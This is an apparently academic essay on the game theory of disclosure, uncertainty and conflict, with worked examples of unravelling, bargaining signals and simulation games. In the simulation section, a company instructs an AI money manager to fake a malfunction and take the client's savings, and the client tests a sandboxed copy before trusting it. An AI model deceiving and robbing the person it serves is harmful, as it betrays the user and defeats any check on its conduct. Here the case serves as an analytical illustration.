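According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which models managers deciding what to tell investors, a disclosure cost rules out unravelling only if it is large enough to offset the benefits of disclosure. If proving her strength costs the strong defender less than 1, she will always do it, because 3 minus the cost is more than the 2 she gets from a minor attack. If the cost is between 1 and 3, it is an equilibrium for both strong and weak defenders to stay silent, but unravelling is also an equilibrium. Once the attacker treats silence as weakness, the strong defender would prove her strength even at a cost of 2.9, because she would keep 0.1 instead of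 suffering a major attack and getting 0. Only a cost above 3 rules out unravelling.

Silence is also weaker evidence that a defender is weak if some strong defenders cannot prove their strength. Ali and colleagues trace this idea to work by Dye in 1985. In this game, the attacker makes a major attack only if he thinks the defender has less than a ¼ chance of being strong. If half of strong defenders can prove their strength, a third of the silent defenders are strong, so he still makes only a minor attack.

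| Share of strong defenders who can prove it | Attack on silent defenders | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Minor | 2 |
| One half | Minor | 2.25 |
| Just under two-thirds | Minor | 2.33 |
| Three-quarters | Major | −3.88 |
| All | Major | −3.5 |

As more defenders become able to prove their strength, the ability at first helps those who have it and hurts nobody. But when the share who have it rises just past two-thirds, the average payoff drops by more than 6. Early experience with a new way of proving strength could therefore mislead people about what happens once most defenders have it.

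### If the AI can bind itself

If the AI could commit to saying nothing, the defender's payoff would return to 2, as Mattsson and colleagues point out. She can do better if the AI commits to disclosing only part of what it knows. Suppose it runs a public test that passes 80 percent of strong defenders and 40 percent of weak ones, and everyone knows these rates. Two-thirds of those who pass are strong, which is just enough for the attacker to leave them alone. Of those who fail, a quarter are strong, just enough to keep him to a minor attack. At these exact rates he is indifferent, but slightly different rates would make him prefer these choices. Since 60 percent pass, the defender averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, the most any policy can give her, while the attacker still gets 1.5.

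Strong defenders who fail the test will still want the AI to prove they are strong. If it does, only weak defenders are left in the failing group, and the attacker makes a major attack on all of them.

### If the attacker has no use for weakness

If a major attack on a weak defender earns the attacker 1 instead of 3, an attacker who discovers weakness prefers a minor attack. Strong defenders still prove their strength and silence still reveals weakness, but a weak defender gets the same 2 as before. The defender averages 2.5 and the attacker 2, so unravelling is now a Pareto improvement. The same holds whenever a major attack on a weak defender earns the attacker less than 2.

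Unravelling therefore helps the strong and isn't harmful in itself, but an analyst has to find out what the other side will do to players exposed as weak.

### Why the strong may keep quiet

A strong side sometimes has reasons to hide its strength. Slantchev (2010) argues in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong state wants to look strong while it bargains but weak if war breaks out, because an opponent who underestimates it is easier to surprise. Lindsey (2018) adds in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that both strong and weak states may conceal what they know so that an uninformed enemy chooses the wrong military strategy. In the game above, if a strong defender got more than 3 from surprising a minor attacker, she would stay silent, and weak defenders could then hide by staying silent too. Such concealment can still lead to wars that proof might have prevented.

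*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) gives another reason to stay silent. A big power is deciding whether to attack a small one that may have advanced weapons. Inspectors can prove whether the weapons exist, but nobody can prove whether the small power's leader is the sort who might share them with terrorists. If he reveals weapons, the big power may conclude that he is that sort and attack. The model has one equilibrium in which he reveals whether he is armed and another in which he never does. If the big power feared such leaders less, only the equilibrium with full disclosure would remain.

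Doubt about whether the small power is armed can even benefit both powers. The big power can't commit to sparing a country that proves to be unarmed, so inspections give the small power a reason to arm. The payoffs in Mattsson and colleagues' game suggest how strong that reason can be. Suppose a weak defender could secretly become strong beforehand. If nobody could prove strength, she would gain nothing, since both kinds of defender get 2. If strength could be proved, she would gain 13, since she would get 3 instead of −10.

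Baliga and Sjöström mention Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove outsiders' doubts because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies to attack. The United States still invaded in 2003. The model allows for such failures, since doubt does not deter some attackers, in which case the small power may be better off disclosing fully. Benson and Wen (2012) are more sceptical of ambiguity. In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, they find that deterrence by doubt is Pareto optimal only under limited conditions and that in other circumstances ambiguity leads to arming and conflict.

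Unravelling also stops if the other side would use full disclosure to take everything it could. In one of Ali and colleagues' examples, a buyer who proves exactly how much she values a good gains nothing, because the seller then charges that amount. The same would happen to a defender who faced demands for tribute and proved exactly how much she would pay for peace. Ali and colleagues show that in such settings, voluntary disclosure has equilibria that give the sender a payoff arbitrarily close to any she could achieve by committing in advance, but also equilibria that are much worse for her.

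A limited choice of responses can have a similar effect. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies a receiver who has too few possible actions to adjust to every small change in her beliefs. Suppose a defender can prove that she belongs to an alliance, and a little over two-thirds of its members are strong. The attacker leaves every member alone, so the strong ones gain nothing by proving more, and the weak ones are safe among them.

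AI systems might be much better than people at proving things about themselves, for example by letting a rival inspect a copy. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which concerns AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level, lists reasons why they might still not disclose. Their willingness to fight may depend on so much detail that they could show it only through simulations that need a lot of computing power, and a rival may be unable to check that they have disclosed everything. A system might also be unable to show how strong it is without exposing a secret vulnerability or technology. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies agreements that make disclosure conditional on how the other side will use the information. Clifton notes that if a system can prove its strength and keep the secret, the usual unravelling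 argument applies again, and a rival can read silence as weakness.

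## Work out whether a better estimate of the opponent makes a fight more likely

If a side can't or won't prove its strength, its rival has to estimate it. Many fights begin when one side misjudges the other, so estimates good enough to leave neither side in doubt would make fights rarer. But a side that goes from knowing nothing about its rival to knowing a little may start making demands that it was previously too cautious to make, and some of those demands will lead to fights.

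### Why well-informed sides should settle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when fighting is costly. He imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can instead pay $20 each to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth ½ × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

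In general, suppose the prize is worth 1, side A would win with probability $p$, and fighting costs the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. A fight is then worth $p-c_A$ to A and $1-p-c_B$ to B, and both sides prefer any deal that gives A a share $x$ with

$$p-c_A<x<p+c_B$$

The width of this range is the total cost of fighting, so there is always some deal that both sides prefer to a fight, however lopsided the odds. Fearon's argument assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize is divisible. He thinks few prizes are truly indivisible, because the sides can usually pay each other or draw lots. He notes that Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

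The sides may still miss these deals if they disagree about the odds. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at $p$ and B puts its own at $r$. A will accept no less than $p-c_A$ and B no less than $r-c_B$, so they can't agree if

$$p+r-1>c_A+c_B$$

If both people in Fearon's example are sure they will win, each holds out for $80 of the $100. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, and they dispute whether it can lead rational states to war. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reply to a proof that it can't. They argue that the proof relies on two implausible assumptions, and that without either one, enough optimism produces war.

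Fearon adds that ignorance alone can't explain a war, because the sides could talk. Fully rational people with the same information would agree on the odds, so if the two sides disagree, at least one has information it hasn't shared. Sharing it would reveal deals that both prefer to fighting, but each side also wants the best possible deal, which gives it a reason to withhold or misrepresent what it knows. In Fearon's model, A makes a demand and B either accepts it or fights. If A knows B's costs of fighting, it demands exactly $p+c_B$, the most B will accept, and nobody fights. If A doesn't know them, B will claim that its costs are low whether or not they are, so A ignores the claim and makes the same demand it would have made without it.

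On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. States can make a warning more believable by taking a step that a bluffing state would be less willing to take, such as mobilising troops. But Fearon points out that such a step often convinces a rival because it creates a real risk of war.

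Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and knew more about its own recent reforms. Fearon uses the case to illustrate how secrecy about capabilities and plans can leave two sides with incompatible expectations.

An estimate that didn't depend on what the opponent says would avoid these problems, which is the main argument for accuracy. Such an estimate would not remove Fearon's other main cause of war, in which even fully informed sides cannot commit to a deal because one of them would later want to break it.

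### What better bargaining can and cannot do

The sides might look for a better way of bargaining, such as arbitration or a longer exchange of offers, instead of better information. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, work out what any bargaining procedure could achieve if either side can always fight instead of accepting the terms. They don't need to examine procedures one by one, because any equilibrium outcome of a complicated procedure is also the outcome of a simple one, in which each side reports what it privately knows, fixed rules turn the reports into a settlement or a war, and neither side gains by lying. So if none of these simple procedures can always prevent war, more complicated ones can't either.

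The results depend on what the sides are unsure about. Suppose they agree on the odds but don't know each other's costs of fighting. An arbitrator can then keep the peace by offering each side a share equal to its chance of winning, which each side prefers to fighting, however low its costs. But any procedure that always keeps the peace must give a side the same expected share whatever its costs. If low-cost sides could expect more, high-cost sides would pretend to have low costs, since doing so would carry no risk of war. A side with lower costs can therefore expect to do better only where war sometimes happens.

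Uncertainty about strength is harder to overcome. Suppose each side is weak or strong with equal probability and knows only its own strength. A strong side beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and equally matched sides have even chances. A strong side expects to win with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.65. If fighting costs each side 0.1, a strong side will insist on an average share of at least 0.55. A procedure that never led to war would have to give weak sides at least 0.55 too, since they could pretend to be strong. No procedure can do this, because the two sides' average shares would add up to at least 1.1 and there is only 1 to share.

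Every procedure in this example therefore sometimes leads to war. Fey and Ramsay prove that this happens whenever the total cost of fighting is below a threshold, which here is 0.65 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.3. If each side's cost were 0.15 or more, both would always accept an even split. An outside power could also guarantee peace by adding 0.1 to the prize.

Better information can make a settlement possible here when bargaining procedures can't. If both sides learn that one is strong and the other weak, the strong side will accept anything above 0.7 and the weak side anything above 0.1, so they can settle.

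### A signal that starts fights

Now suppose only one side is unsure, and only about the other's cost of fighting. A proposer demands a share of a prize worth 1. The responder accepts what is left or fights, and each side would win a fight half the time. Fighting costs the proposer 0.1. It costs the responder 0.1 with probability 0.7 and 0.4 with probability 0.3, and only the responder knows which.

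A fight is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the proposer. It is also worth 0.4 to a responder with low costs, who will accept any demand up to 0.6. It is worth only 0.1 to a responder with high costs, who will accept any demand up to 0.9. Only two demands are worth considering. If the proposer demands 0.6, she gets it for certain. If she demands 0.9, she gets it when his costs are high (probability 0.3) and has to fight when they are low (probability 0.7), for an average of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. She therefore demands 0.6, and nobody fights. Powell (2006) calls this kind of choice a risk-return trade-off, since a more generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side making it.

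Let $q$ be the probability that the proposer assigns to high costs. The larger demand is better for her when $0.9q + 0.4(1 - q) > 0.6$, that is, when $q > 0.4$.

Suppose she now gets a signal of his costs that is right with probability $a$, whichever costs he has. After a "high cost" reading, the probability that his costs really are high is

$$q=\frac{0.3a}{0.3a+0.7(1-a)}$$

This is above 0.4 when $a$ is above 14/23, or about 0.61. After a "low cost" reading, she has even less reason to risk the larger demand, so she still demands 0.6.

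A signal less accurate than 0.61 therefore changes nothing. With a more accurate one, she demands 0.9 after every "high cost" reading, and a fight follows whenever that reading is wrong. The responder has low costs 70 percent of the time, and the signal is wrong with probability 1 − $a$, so the chance of a fight is 0.7(1 − $a$).

The proposer gains 0.3 when she correctly spots high costs and loses 0.2 when she provokes a fight, so her average payoff is

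$$0.6+0.3a\times0.3-0.7(1-a)\times0.2=0.46+0.23a$$

A responder with low costs gets 0.4 whether he settles or fights. One with high costs gets 0.4 if the signal is wrong and 0.1 if it is right. The responder's average payoff is therefore 0.4 − 0.09$a$.

| Accuracy of the signal | Chance of a fight | Proposer | Responder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.61 | 0% | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| Just above 0.61 | 27% | 0.600 | 0.345 | 0.945 |
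| 0.7 | 21% | 0.621 | 0.337 | 0.958 |
| 0.8 | 14% | 0.644 | 0.328 | 0.972 |
| 0.9 | 7% | 0.667 | 0.319 | 0.986 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.690 | 0.310 | 1.000 |

The chance of a fight jumps from zero to 27 percent at the threshold and then falls steadily as accuracy rises. Better information therefore appears to prevent fights if we look only above the threshold, for example from 0.7 to 0.9, but to cause them if we compare no signal with a signal of 0.7.

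The number of fights is also a poor guide to how well the responder does. Nobody fights when the signal is useless or when it is perfect, but the responder averages 0.40 with a useless signal and 0.31 with a perfect one. The entire loss falls on responders with high costs, because the signal exposes their weakness. A settlement without a fight leaves them worse off, much as one did harm in the dispute over the 100 acres.

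The proposer, by contrast, is never worse off with a better signal, even if the responder knows she has it. He sees her demand before he replies, so what she knows doesn't affect which demands he accepts, and Good's argument applies to her.

### If the proposer was already making large demands

The signal causes fights in this example because the proposer is cautious without it. If high and low costs were instead equally likely, demanding 0.9 without a signal would get her ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.65 on average, which is more than 0.6. She would therefore make the larger demand, and they would fight half the time.

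A signal can now only make her more cautious. Once its accuracy passes 0.6, a "low cost" reading persuades her to demand 0.6 instead of 0.9:

| Accuracy of the signal | Chance of a fight | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Just above 0.6 | 20% | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In this example, a signal that is right 80 percent of the time makes fights much rarer and leaves both sides better off. The responder gains because the signal sometimes fails to reveal that his costs are high. He would prefer a signal just accurate enough to restrain his opponent.

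To find out which case applies, an analyst can compare the probability of high costs with the ratio

$$\frac{c_P+c_L}{c_P+c_H}$$

where $c_P$ is the proposer's cost of fighting and $c_L$ and $c_H$ are the responder's low and high costs. Here the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. An uninformed proposer makes the larger demand if high costs are more likely than this. A signal can then only prevent fights. If high costs are less likely than this, nobody fights without a signal, and a signal that changes her behaviour can only add fights unless it is perfect.

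### Learning about strength from noisy news

*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) studies a proposer who is unsure of her chance of winning. The responder knows this chance, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Before making her demand, the proposer hears good or bad news, such as the result of a skirmish. The news is good with a probability equal to her true chance of winning.

Let $C$ be the total cost of fighting. Without news, she makes a demand that leads to war with probability $1-C$. After bad news, the risk is $1-4C^2$ if $C$ is below ½ and zero otherwise. After good news, it is $(\sqrt{1+C^2}-C)^2$, as long as her best demand is less than the whole prize. Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average of the two is the risk before she hears anything. If the two sides have equal costs, the results are:

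| Total cost of fighting | No news | After bad news | After good news | Average with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 84% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 38% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0% | 18% | 9% |

In the first row, bad news leads the proposer to lower her demand from 0.9 to 0.7, but war still becomes more likely because the responder is probably stronger than she thought and her concession isn't large enough to make up for this. In the last row, good news leads her to demand more, which raises the risk of war from 5 to 18 percent.

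Fey concludes that when $C$ is below ¼, or when it is above ¾ and the proposer bears at least ¼ herself, the news has an even chance of raising the risk of war. He also shows that for any number $k$ of such signals, there are costs at which the chance of hearing something that raises the risk is at least $k/(k+1)$, which is five in six for five signals. As the number of signals grows without limit, the risk of war goes to zero.

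These comparisons are between someone who has heard particular news and someone who has heard nothing. Whether a source of news makes war more likely overall depends on the average risk of war across everything it might report. With one signal and equal costs, this average is lower than the original risk unless $C$ is above about 0.9. Fey's model therefore supports the case for accuracy more often than his conclusion suggests. In the exception, the proposer was again cautious to begin with because war was so expensive.

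Fey also asks whether a weak responder would settle early, before news could reveal his weakness. Fey adds a first offer, which the responder can accept before any news arrives. In equilibrium, the responder always rejects it. Only the weakest responders would want to accept, and the proposer knows this, so he demands more than even they would agree to.

### Informing only one side

In the signal example, the fights disappear once the proposer knows everything, but only because the responder has nothing left to learn. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) study two countries that are each unsure of the other's strength. Either can start a war, and if neither does, each gets half the prize. Fey and Ramsay report that whenever both countries expect to do better by fighting, fully informing one of them leads to war, even if they would otherwise have stayed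 at peace.

In one of their examples, each country has poison gas, gas masks or neither, with equal probability, and knows only what it has itself. The first country's chance of winning is:

| | Rival has gas | Rival has masks | Rival has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country has gas | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| First country has masks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First country has neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

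Suppose that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. A country with masks wins with probability (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.57 on average, so war looks slightly better to it than half the prize. But countries with gas attack in equilibrium, so a country with masks knows that its decision matters only if its rival has no gas. Its chance of winning is then one half, which is too low to make up for the loss from war, so it stays peaceful. War breaks out only if at least one country has gas, which happens five times in nine.

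Now suppose the first country learns what its rival has, and the rival knows this. If the first country has gas and the rival has masks, the first country no longer attacks, because it would probably lose. A rival with masks can work out that the first country will never attack it, whatever that country has. The rival's own decision now determines whether they fight, against all three kinds of opponent. Attacking becomes more attractive because these include the opponent with gas, which the rival would beat 70 percent of the time, so the rival attacks.

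| Who knows what both countries have | Chance of war | Average payoff of each country |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 56% | 0.472 |
| Only the first | 78% | 0.461 |
| Both | 44% | 0.478 |

Giving one country perfect information about its rival makes war more likely and leaves both countries worse off. Giving both countries perfect information about each other makes war less likely than when neither had it, and benefits both. Some wars still occur because an even split is the only peaceful outcome in this game. If the countries could adjust the split to match their odds of winning, as in Fearon's model, they would have no reason to fight once both were fully informed.

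Two countries can also go to war when both expect to do worse by fighting than by settling. In Fey and Ramsay's second example, every country expects this, and some have a vulnerability that others can exploit. One equilibrium is peaceful, but in another, war breaks out eight times in nine because vulnerable countries don't attack, while all others do unless their rival attacks first.

### Paying to learn one's own strength

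A player can also get a better estimate of how a fight would go by studying its own strength. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) model a responder who can spend resources to find out how strong he is before he hears the proposer's demand, for instance by holding secret exercises. The proposer doesn't know whether he has done this or what he learned.

Suppose his chance of winning is equally likely to be anything between 0.35 and 0.65, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If he knows only this, he expects 0.4 from a fight, so she demands 0.6 and he accepts. This demand leaves him indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when knowing more is most useful. Half the time his chance of winning is above 0.5, by 0.075 on average, and he would do better to fight. Knowing his chance of winning is therefore worth ½ × 0.075 = 0.0375 to him, and if he expects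 her to demand 0.6, he will give up any amount less than that to learn it.

If learning is free, she assumes that he has learned and lowers her demand to 0.55. He fights if his chance of winning is above 0.55, which happens a third of the time. If learning is fairly expensive, he learns only some of the time, and the formulas of Gibilisco and colleagues give these results:

| Cost of learning | Her demand | Chance that he learns | Chance of a fight | Proposer | Responder |
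|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.55 | 100% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Just under 0.0375 | about 0.60 | 86% | 43% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Over 0.0375 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Fights are most likely when the player who receives the demand finds it moderately expensive to learn whether he is strong, even though he learns less often than when learning is free. At that cost he learns only if he expects a harsh demand, and a harsh demand gives him more reason to fight if he finds that he is strong.

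The pattern has a different cause if the responder's strength is very uncertain and fighting does little damage. The proposer's best demand is then harsher for an informed responder than for an uninformed one. If she doesn't know which she faces, she may make the harsher demand of an uninformed responder, who will reject it. Some of these fights would not have happened if he had learned that he was weak.

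The risk of a fight stays at a third even when learning is free, because the proposer never learns how strong he is. This is the main difference from the signal example, where the side making the demand becomes better informed. In both, though, the sides are at peace when nobody can learn anything, and the first improvement in information that changes their behaviour increases fighting the most.

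### Opponents who keep each other guessing

So far, the uncertainty has been given in advance, but Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show that states can create it themselves. In their models, two states begin with no private information, invest in arms and then bargain. If bargaining fails, they go to war, and the outcome depends on how well armed they are. Across a large class of such models, states have reasons to keep each other uncertain about their arms, even though this creates a risk of war.

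A state might not stick to a predictable level of arms. If a rival were certain that the state had armed heavily, it would offer good terms, and the state could save money by secretly arming less. If the rival were certain that the state had not armed, it would make harsh demands, and the state would regret being unprepared. A state can avoid both problems by making its level of arms unpredictable. Meirowitz and Sartori suggest that this explains why states spend so much on military secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger.

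Their argument complicates the case for accuracy, because an opponent can respond to better estimates by becoming harder to estimate. In the signal example, accuracy could rise to 1 because the responder's costs were fixed. If he could change them in secret, a signal based on his past behaviour might never become that accurate.

### Knowing each other's strength but not what the other knows

Two sides with accurate estimates of each other may still fight if they are wrong about what each other knows. *What the Enemy Knows* (Chadefaux, 2018) examines how a lack of common knowledge affects whether war is rational.

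A variation on the signal example illustrates the problem. Suppose the two sides claim their shares at the same time and fight if the claims add up to more than 1. They have come to expect the division the proposer could get with a take-it-or-leave-it demand, which gives her 0.6 if she doesn't know his costs of fighting and 0.9 if she knows they are high. His costs are high, and she finds out. She wrongly believes he knows that she has found out. She therefore claims 0.9, expecting him to claim 0.1, while he claims 0.4, expecting her to claim 0.6. They fight, and she gets 0.4 and he gets 0.1, even though each knows both sides' costs of fighting.

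They would have settled if he had known what she knew, because he would have claimed 0.1, or if she had realised that he still didn't know it, because she would have claimed 0.6. Her estimate of his costs was already perfect, so improving it could not have prevented this fight.

Sides that take turns making demands may be able to correct such mistakes, since a demand reveals something about what the proposer knows. But more bargaining doesn't always help. Chadefaux adds repeated offers and communication to his model in a supplement, and shows that a game with two rounds and infinitely many possible types of one player has no peaceful equilibrium of the kind he considers.

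### How much of the case for accuracy survives

These results refute the common inference that if uncertainty causes wars, less uncertainty must mean fewer wars. The inference fails most clearly when one side learns and the other doesn't, or when a side learns enough to change its behaviour but not enough to avoid mistakes. The results don't refute Fearon's argument that private information can prevent a deal, because that argument doesn't imply that every piece of information makes a deal more likely.

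The harmful cases also depend on how the sides bargain. In the signal example, the odds are known and each side loses at least 0.1 by fighting, so both would always accept an even split, however accurate the signal. The fights happen because the proposer can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand. She would be reluctant to give up this power, since even without a signal it gets her 0.6 instead of 0.5.

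Evidence from real wars is mixed. According to Fey, Ramsay studied battles and found little support for the idea that wars end because fighting reveals information, while Kaplow and Gartzke found preliminary support for a link between less uncertainty and less conflict. Fey thinks we should expect this, because an average can hide cases in which information has opposite effects.

The best guide is therefore how the sides behave now. If they often fight because they overestimate themselves or demand too much, even a rough improvement in their estimates is likely to reduce fighting. If they are at peace because neither is sure how far it can push the other, a rough improvement is more dangerous. AI systems that avoid conflict only because they can't yet predict each other would be in this second position. They might fight more as their predictions improved, until both sides could predict each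 other very accurately.

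## Work out what happens when one agent can simulate another

The proposer in the signal example could only estimate her opponent's costs. If her opponent were a computer program, she might instead run a copy of it and see which demands it accepts. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can do this. The simulator may pay a cost $c$ to learn exactly what the other player will do, and then makes her best response. He knows that she has this option and what it costs, but he can't tell whether she has used it.

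The responder's costs were fixed, but a simulated player can change his plan if he expects the other player to simulate him. This can help or hurt either player.

### Checking an AI before trusting it

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

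| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it for 7 | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the option in the last row, Bobble would defect on anyone who trusted it, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. Alice gets that option when Bobble shares some of the AI's code and she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox. She then trusts the AI only if the copy cooperates.

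If Alice simulated Bobble every time, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would defect. Both therefore choose at random in the equilibrium with simulation. Let $q$ be the probability that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, trusting blindly is worth $25(1-q)-100q$ to Alice and simulating is worth $25(1-q)-7$, so she is indifferent when $q$ is 7 percent. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating. By defecting it gets 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so it is indifferent when she simulates with probability 5/6. Alice then averages 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, and Bobble averages 25.

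Full cooperation would have earned them 50 together, so they lose 8.75. About 5.8 of that goes to programmers, and the rest is profit they miss when Alice catches the AI defecting and walks out.

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of simulating as the extra payoff the simulator would get from learning the other player's action for free, given how likely he is to take each one. If he takes action $b$ with probability $\pi(b)$, and $u(a,b)$ is her payoff when she replies with $a$, it is

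$$\sum_b \pi(b)\max_a u(a,b)\;-\;\max_a\sum_b \pi(b)\,u(a,b)$$

Here simulating saves Alice a loss of 100 with probability 0.07, so its value is 7, equal to its cost. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the two are equal in any equilibrium in which the simulator only sometimes simulates. Alice would never simulate if the value were below the cost, and always would if it were above. This value takes Bobble's behaviour as given. The value of information used so far instead compares equilibria with and without the option to simulate, and it is 16.25 for Alice and 25 for Bobble.

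Alice simulates Bobble with probability 5/6 at any cost $c$ between 0 and 20, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she pays. Bobble defects with a probability of $c$ percent, so it defects less often as the price falls. Alice's average payoff is $25-1.25c$, which rises to 23.75 if the programmer charges only $1,000. Young and Belmonte's oracle had a similar effect once its answers were cheap enough.

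The old outcome is still an equilibrium, though. If Bobble defects at least 72 percent of the time, simulating Bobble isn't worth the 7 Alice would have to pay, and she walks out as before. That equilibrium disappears only if someone pays her to simulate.

The trust game is one case of a general theorem. A commitment outcome is the result when the simulated player openly fixes his action first and the simulator then responds. In the trust game, it is 25 each. Theorem 5 of Kovařík and colleagues covers games in which every commitment outcome is strictly better for both players than every Nash equilibrium. It also requires that whenever the simulator has two equally good responses, the other player doesn't care which she picks. In these games, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, it creates a new equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any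 old one. Simulation can therefore help when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player.

### When being predictable is an advantage

Simulation follows the usual rule for zero-sum games. Whatever it costs, having the option can't hurt the simulator or help the other player. Suppose the other player thinks of a number from 1 to 10 and the simulator guesses it. He pays her 1 if she is right, and she pays him 1 if she is wrong. She loses 0.8 on average if she has to guess, and wins 1 every time if she can simulate him for free.

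Outside zero-sum games the simulator can lose. Kovařík and colleagues call this one the commitment game, with the simulator's payoff first:

| | He chooses Left | He chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| She chooses Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for him whatever she does, so she plays Down. She gets 2 and he gets 1. Now suppose someone pays her a trivial sum to simulate him, so that she always does. He knows she will answer Left with Down, giving him 1, and Right with Up, giving him 2, so he chooses Right. His payoff rises to 2 and hers falls to 1. She is in the same position as the manufacturer who had to watch the leader's output before choosing her own.

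If simulating carries a small penalty, the original equilibrium remains, but there is also one in which she simulates half the time and gets slightly less than 1. So even with the penalty, having the option to simulate can leave her worse off, although she is free to ignore it.

The same reversal could happen in bargaining. In the signal example, the proposer gained by learning the responder's costs. Suppose instead that she learns nothing about them but always simulates the program that will reply for him. He can then write a program that fights unless it gets 0.59. A fight is worth only 0.4 to her, so she demands 0.41, and he gets nearly twice the 0.31 he averaged when she knew his costs. Nobody fights in either case. But if she skipped the simulation and demanded 0.6 as before, his program would start a fight that is bad for both of them. The result also depends on his being unable to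 change the program after she makes her demand, because once she has demanded 0.6, accepting is at least as good for him as fighting.

In games like Chicken, where each side wants the other to back down, simulation can prevent collisions and still hurt the simulator. Suppose two self-driving lorries meet at a one-lane bridge. The lorry that crosses first gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0, and if both go, they crash and each gets −1. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one lorry always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each goes with probability 3/5, so they crash 36 percent of the time and average 0.6 each.

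Now suppose one lorry's operator is paid slightly to simulate the other lorry. The simulated lorry goes, knowing that the simulator will see this and wait. Leaving aside the small payment, the effect depends on which equilibrium they were in before:

| What the lorries did before | Chance of a crash before | Change for the simulator | Change for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose at random | 36% | +0.4 | +2.4 |
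| The simulator went first | 0% | −2 | +2 |
| The other went first | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Simulation prevents every crash, and the lorry that others can simulate gets the right of way, much like the owner of Schelling's send-only radio. When the players want the same thing, simulation only helps. In the Left–Right game from the first section, paying one player to simulate the other removes the equilibrium in which both get only 1.

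### When cooperation depends on a secret

Simulation can also hurt both players. In another example, she proposes a joint project that would earn 100 for each of them. If he agrees, he puts his share in an account with a four-letter password, of which there are 456,976. She can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess gives her 200 and leaves him with −10, while a wrong one sends her to jail, which is worth −999 to her and 123 to him. (For his extra 23, Kovařík and colleagues cite a study of *Schadenfreude*.)

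Without simulation, she has almost no chance of guessing his password, so she leaves the account alone and each gets 100. If she can simulate his choice for free, she will rob him, so he turns the project down and both get nothing.

Charging her to simulate him saves the project only if the price is at least 100, the amount she gains by stealing. At a price of 50, the value of simulating has to equal 50, so he agrees to the project only half the time. She simulates often enough (10 times in 11) that he gains nothing on average from agreeing. Her average payoff is 50, half of what she had when she couldn't simulate him, so she would pay to be unable to predict him.

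Sometimes an intermediate price for simulation is best for everyone. Kovařík and colleagues combine the password game with an unfair guessing game. Alice can walk out or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he secretly picks one of two games. The first is the joint project, worth 100 to each of them. If Alice knows the password, she can steal Bob's share, which leaves him slightly worse off than if he had stayed out. In the second game, Bob wins 150 from Alice unless she guesses his number, in which case he pays her 150. She can guess it only by simulating him.

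| Cost of simulating | What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to use | Bob would pick the guessing game, so Alice walks out | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | Bob nearly always picks the joint project | about 99 | about 75 |
| Free | Alice would rob Bob, so he stays out | 0 | 0 |

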